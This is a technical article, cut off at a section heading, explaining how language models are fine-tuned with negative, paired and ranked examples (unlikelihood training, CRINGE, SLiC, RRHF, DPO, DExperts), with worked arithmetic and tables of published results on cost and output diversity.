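# Training language models on negative and ranked examples: CRINGE, SLiC, RRHF and their effects on cost and output diversity

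## How language models learn from good, bad and ranked answers

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and then train it further to answer questions usefully and avoid unwanted answers. The simplest further training shows the model good answers to copy. Training on negative and ranked examples adds answers that the model should not give, or several answers to one question ranked by quality. Early methods of this kind include unlikelihood training, CRINGE, SLiC and RRHF. Researchers at Facebook (later Meta), Google, Alibaba and several universities published them between 2019 and 2023, the later ones as simpler substitutes for reinforcement learning.

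### From tokens to the likelihood of an answer

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. With $s_i$ for the logit of token $i$:

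$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a model is given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and has already produced "It is". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only three tokens can come next: "Canberra" with a logit of 2, "Sydney" with 3 and "Melbourne" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.259, 0.705 and 0.035. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model would answer "Sydney" every time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the model would correctly answer "Canberra" about one time in four.

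The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "It" had a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.9, then "It is Canberra" has 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.259, or about 0.14. Products of hundreds of such numbers become too small to handle, so practitioners add logarithms instead. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the log likelihood is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

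where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. "It is Canberra" comes to −0.51 − 0.11 − 1.35 = −1.97, and "It is Sydney" to −0.97. Values nearer zero mean more likely, so the wrong answer leads by one unit. That is exactly the gap between the two logits, because the answers share their other tokens. Unlikelihood training and CRINGE work on single tokens; SLiC and RRHF work on the sum for a whole answer. The sum has one awkward property. Each extra token adds another negative number, so long answers tend to score below short ones, and some methods divide by length to correct for it.

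### Supervised fine-tuning and its blind spot

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log likelihood of one good answer to each prompt. At each position, it pushes the correct token's logit up with a strength of one minus that token's probability, and pushes every other token's logit down with a strength equal to its own probability. In the example, "Canberra" is pushed up with a strength of 0.741, while "Sydney" is pushed down with a strength of 0.705 and "Melbourne" with a strength of 0.035.

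SFT never compares two answers, so it lowers the probability of "Sydney" only because the word was probable, not because it was wrong. It lowers equally good answers in the same way. For example, training on "It is Canberra" pushes down "The", the first word of "The capital is Canberra", exactly as hard as it would push down a nonsense word of the same probability.

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to the data in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, the paper that introduced SLiC. If a dataset had many answers to every prompt, their relative frequencies would teach the model how much probability to give each one. Most datasets have only one answer per prompt, so the model learns to give fairly high probability to plausible answers but is not directly trained to rank them, and has to generalise. One already known symptom is that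 the output eventually gets worse as software searches more widely for the model's most probable output.

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) blamed the likelihood objective itself for dull, repetitive text. In their view, it pays too little attention to which token is most probable, and it trains the model to predict the next token but not to write a whole passage. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates the model towards specific text, token by token, whereas preference training acts on whole responses and can show the model what a better response looks like and which kinds to avoid.

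### Four kinds of feedback

The same prompt can carry four kinds of feedback, and each leaves something different unsettled.

| Feedback | Example for "What is the capital of Australia?" | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Good example | "It is Canberra." | How good or bad any other answer is |
| Bad (negative) example | "It is Sydney.", marked as unwanted | What the right answer is, and which token is at fault |
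| Preferred and rejected answer | "It is Canberra." above "It is Sydney." | Whether the preferred answer is good in itself |
| Ranked candidates | "It is Canberra." above "Canberra or Sydney." above "It is Sydney." above "Ask someone else." | How far apart neighbours in the list are |

Labelling an example good or bad is an absolute judgement, whereas pairs and ranked lists only record which responses are better than others. Someone who sees only "It is Sydney." and "Ask someone else." may well prefer the first, and the training data will then record a false answer as the preferred one. In *The CRINGE Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) noted that a ranking may contain no response that anybody wants, and they worked only with positive and negative examples.

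People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A ranked list also provides many comparisons at once, because $k$ answers form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. Four answers yield six comparisons, and nine yield thirty-six.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

CRINGE's successors set out to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already contained the method's main parts. The standard version for most later papers comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its results gave people a good reason to use RLHF, since labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3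 with 175 billion.

InstructGPT's training began with SFT, on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of a further set of prompts, and the researchers used all the resulting pairs to train a reward model. This is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, as a score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

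$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and its output here is the predicted chance that a person prefers $y_w$. This is the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If $y_w$ scores one point higher, the predicted chance is 73 per cent. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so a reward model learns from rather noisy judgements.

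In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse, and it limits the size of each change. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Drawing training answers from the current model is called on-policy sampling.

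A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and PPO will exploit its mistakes. As Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, explain, a model with nothing to hold it back may learn to produce gibberish that happens to score well. The usual restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The language model under training, $\pi$, then has to maximise

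$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the model's own answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model (a frozen copy from before this stage), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single answer the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Suppose training raised "It is Canberra" from a probability of 0.14 to 0.56. The ratio is 4, its logarithm 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the change costs 0.14 points of reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model in the territory where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety, since the highest reward alone would favour collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

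Standard PPO keeps four models in memory together, according to *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023): the policy, which is the language model under training; the reward model; the reference model; and a value model, which estimates the expected score that PPO's update compares with the actual one. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adds that the reward and value models can each be about as large as the policy, and that generating answers inside the training loop slows every step.

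Best-of-n sampling is a much cruder way to use a reward model, and it requires no retraining. The language model writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With the toy model above, four samples that continue "It is" contain at least one "Canberra" about 70 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for a single sample, so a perfect scorer would nearly triple the success rate. However, the model must generate $n$ answers for every question. Developers can instead do the sampling once and fine-tune the model on the winning answers, but this discards the losing ones. RRHF is designed to provide the benefit of best-of-n without the repeated sampling, and to learn from the losing answers too.

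### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found that the separate reward model could go. For any reward $r$, mathematicians know the exact form of the model that maximises the penalised objective: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that everything adds up to one. Read backwards, the same equation expresses the reward of an answer as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, the core of direct preference optimization (DPO):

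$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This loss compares how much the log likelihood of each answer has changed since the start of training, and it trains the model to make the change for the preferred answer exceed the change for the rejected one. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the log likelihood of "It is Canberra" then rises by 0.5 and that of "It is Sydney" falls by 1.5, the difference between the changes is 2, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.60.

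DPO measures how much each answer's probability has changed from the starting point, not which answer is more probable, so the loss can fall while "Sydney" is still more probable than "Canberra". The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If the log-probability of "Canberra" had fallen by 1 and that of "Sydney" by 3, the loss would still be 0.60.

The formula also gives a training pair more weight the more strongly the model's changes so far favour the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. DPO uses only a fixed set of pairs, the model and its frozen copy, with no value model or sampling during training, so *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens it to supervised learning.

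### The order in which the methods appeared

Unlikelihood training, published in August 2019, penalises unwanted tokens. SLiC, published in October 2022, trains a model to rank its own candidate answers by their similarity to a reference text. CRINGE appeared a month later and again used negative examples. RRHF, published in April 2023, uses ranked candidates from any source, including other models and people. DPO and SLiC-HF, which replaces SLiC's similarity measure with human preferences, both appeared in May 2023.

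Surveys disagree about how to group these methods. Shen and colleagues classify CRINGE, SLiC, RRHF and DPO as supervised learning from ranking-based feedback, though this fits CRINGE only loosely because it uses no rankings. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, group methods by whether the training answers are collected during training ("online") or beforehand ("offline"). They classify standard DPO as offline and RRHF as online, although RRHF normally collects its answers before training starts.

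According to Lambert, DPO and its many variants then dominated openly published training recipes from late 2023 through 2024. Developers of leading models now combine SFT and preference training with large amounts of reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning continues to prevail even though the alternatives are far simpler.

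In 2023, Shen and colleagues criticized a related method, in which a second model trained on toxic text steers the first. They said such methods use too many resources and make a model's outputs less varied or worse. Both criticisms could apply more widely to training on bad examples.

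## Penalising unwanted words: unlikelihood training and CRINGE

Welleck and colleagues invented unlikelihood training to make language models less repetitive. Their models, when trained only on likelihood, often got stuck in loops. Given the start of a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages, one model alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian", then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. The oldest method in this family therefore used negative examples to make text more varied, although critics later said that such training made text less varied.

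### How the unlikelihood penalty works

The method needs a list of tokens that the model should not produce at a given position. If the model gives one of them a probability $p$, the penalty is

$$-\log(1 - p)$$

This is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 1 per cent, 0.69 at 50 per cent and 4.6 at 99 per cent. Welleck and colleagues added it to the ordinary loss, so that each position in the text contributes

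$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The first term raises the probability of the correct token $x_t$, as in SFT. The sum runs over the negative candidates $C_t$, and $\alpha$ sets their weight.

Gradient descent on the penalty alone lowers the bad token's logit in proportion to $p$ and raises the logit of every other token $j$ in proportion to $p_j \cdot p/(1-p)$. The total increase equals the decrease, and tokens that were already probable get the largest share of it.

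In the earlier question about the capital of Australia, suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 after "It is", "Canberra" 0.3, "Melbourne" 0.09 and "Perth" 0.01. If "Sydney" is the negative candidate, one step changes the four logits in proportion to −0.6, +0.45, +0.135 and +0.015. "Canberra" gains most only because it was the most probable of the rest. The loss contains no information about which of them is right, so the wrong answers "Melbourne" and "Perth" gain too.

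Supplying the right answer does not always remove this side effect. SFT on "Canberra" alone would push "Melbourne" down by 0.09, but adding the penalty at $\alpha = 1$ pushes it up by 0.045 instead. Welleck and colleagues' gradient analysis shows that, in general, when $\alpha = 1$, every other token rises once the bad token holds more than half of the probability.

### The repetition experiments of 2019

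The main experiments used a 16-layer transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. Welleck and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty. In the token-level version, the negative candidates at each position were all the earlier words in the passage except the correct next word, so no labelling was needed. This discourages repeats and also very common words, because they have usually appeared already.

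The sequence-level version is a short round of fine-tuning after the main training. The model reads 50 words and continues them with 100 of its own, and the loss penalises each word in any run of words that repeats one the model has already written. The fine-tuning took 1,500 updates, about half of them ordinary updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the main training.

The table gives the results on held-out articles, first for greedy decoding and then for beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and looks for the most probable complete text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

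| Training | Four-word runs that repeat (greedy / beam) | Different words used (greedy / beam) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% / 52.3% | 10,800 / 9,500 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% / 33.6% | 13,200 / 11,700 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% / 1.9% | 13,100 / 18,300 | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% / 1.3% | 15,400 / 19,100 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 19,800 | – |

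With both penalties and beam search, the model used twice as many different words as before and came close to the human count. Perplexity got only slightly worse wherever the token-level penalty was used.

Crowdworkers who compared continuations preferred the model with both penalties to the baseline in 41 of 50 cases. They preferred the model with only the token-level penalty in 17 of 30, which could easily be chance. Human text still beat the best model by 46 to 26.

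The improvement depends heavily on how the software picks words. Loops occur mainly with greedy decoding and beam search. Under nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 90 per cent of the probability, the baseline repeated only 1.5 per cent of its four-word runs and used 26,900 different words, more than the human text did. The two penalties raised the word count to 32,400. A higher count is not necessarily better, and Welleck and colleagues remark that the sampling settings may be too loose. Crowdworkers preferred the penalised model with beam search to the baseline with nucleus sampling by 47 to 33, which was not statistically significant, while a small group of language researchers preferred it by 30 to 6.

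A side experiment shows how much the choice of negative examples matters. Welleck and colleagues penalised a random selection of the words the model had written, instead of repeated words. Penalising a tenth of the words cut repetition under greedy decoding from 42.9 to 25.3 per cent. Penalising nine tenths left repetition unchanged and halved the number of different words, from 10,600 to 5,300, although beam search showed no such loss.

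The results for OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 were more mixed. Sequence-level fine-tuning cut repetition from 50.6 to 4.2 per cent, but the number of different words the model predicted as most probable fell from 13,300 to 11,300. Most of that fall probably came from the narrower training text, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia articles reduced the number to 11,800. The penalty also made predictions somewhat less accurate, with a perplexity of 18.5, against 15.8 after ordinary fine-tuning.

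All these counts cover the words within continuations and across a large set of them. They don't measure whether a model would answer the same prompt differently if given it ten times. Later complaints about lost diversity are mostly about that kind of variation.

Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, combined the unlikelihood penalty with reinforcement learning because some faults, such as toxicity as scored by a classifier, are hard to turn into a list of bad tokens. Their reward was the share of four-token sequences in a continuation that were not repeats, and training alternated between this reward, the sequence-level penalty and ordinary likelihood. On the smaller version of GPT-2, repetition under greedy decoding fell from 5.6 per cent with the penalty alone to below 1 per cent, with similar perplexity and slightly more varied predictions. Under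 loose nucleus sampling, the two methods performed equally well.

### How CRINGE works

Repetition is easy for software to find. A toxic or contradictory reply is harder, because somebody has to judge it, and the judgement usually covers the whole reply and names no better alternative. Adolphs and colleagues designed CRINGE for data of this kind. The name stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". An earlier contrastive loss, which they took as their starting point, had avoided raising other undesirable tokens along with the good ones, but it needed to know the correct token at each position. CRINGE borrows a substitute from the model's own predictions:

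1. Take a reply that carries a "bad" label and go through it token by token.
2. At each position, find the $k$ tokens to which the model gives the highest logits, leaving out the token that actually stands there.
3. Draw one of these $k$ tokens at random, with the softmax of their logits as the odds. This is the rival.
4. Compare the logit of the bad token, $s_{\text{neg}}$, with that of the rival, $s_{\text{pos}}$, using the loss

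$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{neg}} - s_{\text{pos}}}\big)$$

This is the same function used to train a reward model in RLHF, applied to the logits of two tokens instead of the scores of two answers. The model is trained on good replies with ordinary SFT, and the total loss is the SFT loss plus $\alpha$ times the CRINGE loss. In the experiments, $k$ was 5 and $\alpha$ ranged from 0.5 to 5.

In the iterative version, after a full round of training, the language model generates new replies to the training prompts, and a classifier trained on the original labels marks each one good or bad. The new replies are added to the dataset, and training starts again. Adolphs and colleagues ran at most two rounds. The classifier has much the same role as the reward model in PPO, but the language model generates replies between rounds rather than at every training step.

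In the four-token example with $k = 2$, the alternatives to "Sydney" are "Canberra" and "Melbourne", drawn with probabilities 0.77 and 0.23. If "Canberra" is drawn, its logit and that of "Sydney" move apart with a strength of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67 each. If "Melbourne" is drawn, the strength is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.09), or 0.87. The table shows the average over many draws beside the unlikelihood push, and the probabilities that would result if a single step moved the logits by exactly these amounts. Real steps are far smaller and change the network's parameters, so they move the logits only indirectly.

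| Next token | Probability | Unlikelihood push | Probability after | Average CRINGE push | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (bad) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.36 | −0.71 | 0.32 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | +0.45 | 0.52 | +0.51 | 0.55 |
| Melbourne | 0.09 | +0.135 | 0.11 | +0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perth | 0.01 | +0.015 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The two losses have nearly the same effect here. CRINGE raises only the logits of tokens that the model already ranks highly, so it does not raise "Perth". This avoids promoting low-ranked nonsense, but "Melbourne" still gains slightly more than it does under unlikelihood training. If the model's top alternatives are also bad, CRINGE will promote them.

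Whole-reply labels are another source of error. When "It is Sydney" is labelled as a bad reply, CRINGE lowers the probability of "It" and "is" too, although only "Sydney" is wrong. Only the good examples, which contain the same ordinary words, raise those probabilities again.

### Why both penalties fade

Suppose training has reduced the probability of "Sydney" to 0.01 and the other three tokens have kept their relative proportions. The unlikelihood push on the logit of "Sydney" is now −0.01, compared with −0.60 before, and the average CRINGE push is −0.02, compared with −0.71. Both methods nearly stop pushing a token down once it has become unlikely. A penalty that minimised the log probability of the bad token would instead push with strength $1 - p$, which approaches its maximum as the token disappears. Some losses on whole answers have the same problem.

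Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, proved in general that under unlikelihood training the pushes on all logits, ignoring their signs, add up to twice the probability of the bad tokens (in the example, 1.2 is twice 0.6). The penalty therefore weakens as bad tokens become less likely, which the paper also shows in practice. Its models translate sentences into formal diagrams of their meaning, and a program identifies next tokens that would break the rules of the notation. After 10 per cent of training, models with a penalty on those tokens scored 3.6 to 11.0 points higher on a measure of how well their diagrams matched the correct ones, but the lead then shrank. With limited data, ordinary training on correct diagrams alone cut the probability of rule-breaking tokens from 14 per cent to below 2 per cent within the first sixth of the run, which left little for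 the penalty to reduce.

Such a penalty is therefore most useful where ordinary training leaves the bad tokens probable, as with toxic replies. Adolphs and colleagues point out that people on internet forums often answer one insult with another. A model trained to imitate forum conversations learns to do the same.

### CRINGE in three dialogue tasks

Adolphs and colleagues tested CRINGE on three tasks, using chatbots from Meta's BlenderBot family. The models had 400 million parameters for the first two tasks and 2.7 billion for the third. In the safety task, the models replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia, and a classifier counted the safe replies. In the contradiction task, another classifier counted the replies that were consistent with the conversation so far. The third task, FITS, used about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of the chatbot's replies as good or bad.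 Its measure was F1, the word overlap between the model's reply and one that a person had judged to be right or written as the right reply, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Safe replies | Consistent replies | FITS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Reranking by a classifier | 74.6% | 87.0% | 16.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 94.7% | 16.8 |
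| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

Reranking leaves the chatbot unchanged and picks the best of several candidate replies. Director adds a second output layer that classifies each possible next token as good or bad as the model generates text. On FITS, a Director variant whose two layers share parameters scored 17.5, better than the standard version.

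CRINGE's clearest advantage over unlikelihood training is on the safety task, where one round of CRINGE led to fewer than half as many unsafe replies. On FITS, the gap is 0.3 points. One round of CRINGE was about as good as Director on safety and slightly better on consistency, and unlike Director, it needs no change to the network.

The 99.9 per cent may be inflated, because the classifier that scored the replies had also labelled the training data for the second round. The model could have learned to satisfy that particular classifier. Adolphs and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Perspective, a separate toxicity detector. It rated 77.2 per cent of the original chatbot's replies as safe, compared with 93.8 per cent after unlikelihood training, 99.9 per cent after repeated CRINGE and 100 per cent for Director. These results confirm CRINGE's improvement over the original chatbot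 but not its lead over Director.

A chatbot can also become safe by giving everyone the same bland reply. Adolphs and colleagues checked for this by measuring F1 against human replies in ConvAI2, a set of ordinary friendly conversations. F1 rose from 15.9 to 16.6 after safety training and from 18.0 to 18.4 after contradiction training, so the models had not lost their general ability to converse.

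This check did not cover the toxic prompts. The paper prints three of CRINGE's replies to such prompts. One opens with "I'm sorry to hear that" and the other two with "I'm sorry you feel that way", after which the model asks about hobbies or pets, or offers comfort. Three replies are too few to establish a pattern, but they are what one would expect if the model had become more uniform where the penalty applied. F1 could not detect such a change, and Adolphs and colleagues did not measure how much the replies differed.

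Repeating the training also made the model worse on unfamiliar topics in FITS. The second round raised F1 from 17.5 to 18.0 on conversations about familiar topics, but on topics absent from the training data, it lowered F1 from 18.4 to 17.8 and worsened perplexity from 9.6 to 11.6. Unlikelihood training had the highest F1 on the new topics, at 18.5. Adolphs and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning the model adapted too closely to its training conversations, but they did not establish the cause.

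The CRINGE paper lists further limits. The method depends on honest labels, and users of a public chatbot sometimes give false feedback on purpose. It also assumes that the model is already good enough to supply sensible alternatives to the unwanted words. The paper tests only two model sizes and does not analyse what happens as models grow. Removing one fault sometimes lowered performance elsewhere, a trade-off that developers can adjust through $\alpha$ or the number of training rounds.

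### From bad replies to preference pairs

By the end of 2023, most alignment data came as preference pairs, which CRINGE could not use directly. A rejected answer may be decent and only slightly worse than the preferred one. Labelling the preferred answer good and the rejected one bad, then penalising the rejected one without limit, would in such cases teach the model to avoid good text.

*Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023) solved this with a soft margin. The new loss, Pairwise CRINGE, multiplies the CRINGE training signal for each pair by a gate between 0 and 1:

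$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - \big[\log P(y_w \mid x) - \log P(y_l \mid x)\big]}{\tau}\right)$$

The expression in square brackets is the preferred answer's lead in log likelihood. $b$ sets how large a lead is needed to close the gate, and $\tau$ sets how gradually it closes. With $b = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, a pair gets a weight of 0.73 when the rejected answer leads by one unit. When the preferred answer leads by five units, the weight is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no effect. DPO weights its pairs in a similar way, but Pairwise CRINGE uses the model's own likelihoods and needs no reference model or KL penalty.

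Pairwise CRINGE beat both PPO and DPO on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark in which language models stand in for human judges and compare answers to general instructions. Like the original CRINGE, it used repeated rounds of training, and these were important for the result. Standard DPO has no such rounds, but *Some things are more CRINGE than others* extends it to several rounds in the same way, so some of Pairwise CRINGE's advantage over standard DPO may come from the rounds rather than the loss. The comparison with PPO also has a weakness, because it used a ready-made PPO model from AlpacaFarm's creators without retuning it for this test.

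### Narrower penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps these penalties but applies them to far fewer tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) targets stock phrases that mark fiction as machine-written. In stories by Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, for example, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text. Whenever the model writes a phrase from a banned list, the software returns to the phrase's first token, makes that token less probable and lets the model try again. Each correction yields one bad token and several plausible alternatives at the same position, information that CRINGE lacked and had to approximate.

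They then train the model on these events with a method they call final token preference optimization (FTPO). For each alternative, with logit $s_{\text{alt}}$, the core of the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,m + s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{alt}}}\big)$$

With the margin $m$ set to zero, this is the CRINGE loss. Paech and colleagues cite unlikelihood training but not CRINGE, so they may well have arrived at the formula independently. They add to it by removing the training signal for an alternative once that alternative leads the bad token by the margin. They also add penalties that keep all logits near their original values, loosely for the bad token and its alternatives and tightly for the rest of the vocabulary.

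They trained Gemma with FTPO and with DPO on the same pairs, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned phrases. Lexical diversity combines several measures of how many different words and short phrases a text contains, scaled so that Gemma scores 100 before this training.

| Method and list size | Reduction in banned phrases | Lexical diversity | Writing quality (untrained model: 67.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
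| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 101 | 68.9 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 98 | 67.3 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 95 | 67.5 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 91 | 63.0 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 82 | 58.2 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 74 | 54.6 |

These results show that developers can suppress thousands of phrases without making the vocabulary much less varied, but that training on the same data with the wrong loss makes it considerably less varied. DPO could achieve higher quality than these figures show, since a stronger pull towards the reference model reduced the damage, though it also weakened the suppression. GPT-5 graded the writing, and nobody has repeated the grading with human readers.

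Writing quality depended on these restraints. When Paech and colleagues trained FTPO harder and let the signal continue up to a much larger lead, quality fell from 67.9 to 19.6. When they removed the pull on the logits of the bad token and its alternatives, it fell to 39.7. The contrast between a bad token and its alternatives can still be disruptive even though it fades, because it first has to push the model's favourite token a long way down, and the disturbance can spread to the rest of the vocabulary.

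Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, found a different fault in plain unlikelihood training. It pushes down a bad token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, so the push is strongest on tokens the model is nearly certain of. In faulty reasoning, those are mostly commas, spaces and fixed expressions, not the mistakes. This argument is more convincing than the paper's warning about exploding gradients. The loss does grow without limit, but by the paper's own derivation the push on the logit never exceeds the token's probability.

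Their remedy has two parts. First, the model writes a description of a careless student for each mathematics problem. They penalise a token only if a frozen copy of the model assigns it a higher probability with this description in the prompt than without it, and they weight the penalty by the size of the difference. Second, they replace $-\log(1-p)$ with $1/(2-p)$. The resulting push against a token is strongest at a probability of about two thirds and shrinks for near-certain tokens. At 0.99 it is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the original penalty. A small KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and without it training collapsed midway.

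Pei and colleagues trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models this way, without showing them any correct answers. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for the 4-billion model and 6.0 for the 8-billion model. It is less clear why the method works. Using random Wikipedia articles in place of the careless student worked about as well, so the method may not be isolating careless reasoning.

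Pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight sampled solutions is correct, is a better indicator of diversity, because a model that solves each problem in only one way gains little from eight attempts. Pass@8 rose by 7.2, 8.3 and 9.7 points for the three models. A rival method, which trains a model to imitate solutions it would write when shown the correct answer, raised pass@8 by 3.9 points on the smallest model and did not improve it on the two larger ones. Reinforcement learning that uses only wrong answers is closely related to this approach.

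*Pivot-SD* (2026) applies the original penalty to masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. It selects a few pivotal tokens in each solution, raises their likelihood if the final answer was correct and applies $-\log(1-p)$ to them if it was wrong. This avoids penalising the sound algebra that failed solutions often contain.

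## Steering with a model trained on bad text

Negative examples can also be used to steer a model without changing its weights. Developers train a second model to produce the unwanted text, then lower the probability of the tokens it favours as the main model writes. Shen and colleagues' complaints about cost and lost variety were about one version of this approach, not CRINGE or the ranking methods.

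### Subtracting one model from another

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, gave the idea its most general form. Three models read the same text: the main model, an "expert" fine-tuned on wanted text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on unwanted text. If their logits for the next token are $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$, the software samples from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

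where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The software first discards every token outside the main model's nucleus, so the other two models cannot bring in a word that the main model finds implausible.

In the opening example, the main model gave "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" logits of 2, 3 and 0. Suppose an anti-expert trained on wrong answers gives them 1, 4 and 1, and an expert trained on right answers gives them 3, 3 and 0. With $\alpha = 1$, "Canberra" gets 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, "Sydney" gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 and "Melbourne" gets 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The probability of "Canberra" rises from 26 to 88 per cent.

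A developer who has only bad examples can use the main model as the expert, so the formula becomes $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$. In the example, the probability of "Canberra" then reaches 72 per cent.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic. Each model then wrote 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The diversity score is the number of different three-word sequences across the 25 continuations divided by the length of the text, so it reflects whether a model varies its answers to the same prompt.

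| Model | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52% | 25 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| With anti-expert only | 19% | 52 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| With expert and anti-expert | 13% | 32 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Using only bad examples made the text less varied and less fluent, and adding good examples removed nearly all of the loss in variety. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a better contrast. An anti-expert trained on comments differs from GPT-2 in more than toxicity, so subtracting it probably also penalises other features typical of comment sections. An expert trained on harmless comments shares these features, so they cancel out.

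Bad examples also don't show the model what to write instead. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues chose prompts that GPT-2 had always continued in a negative tone. Using an anti-expert trained on negative film reviews alone made only 4 per cent of the continuations positive, compared with 36 per cent for the full method.

### Self-debiasing: one model in both roles

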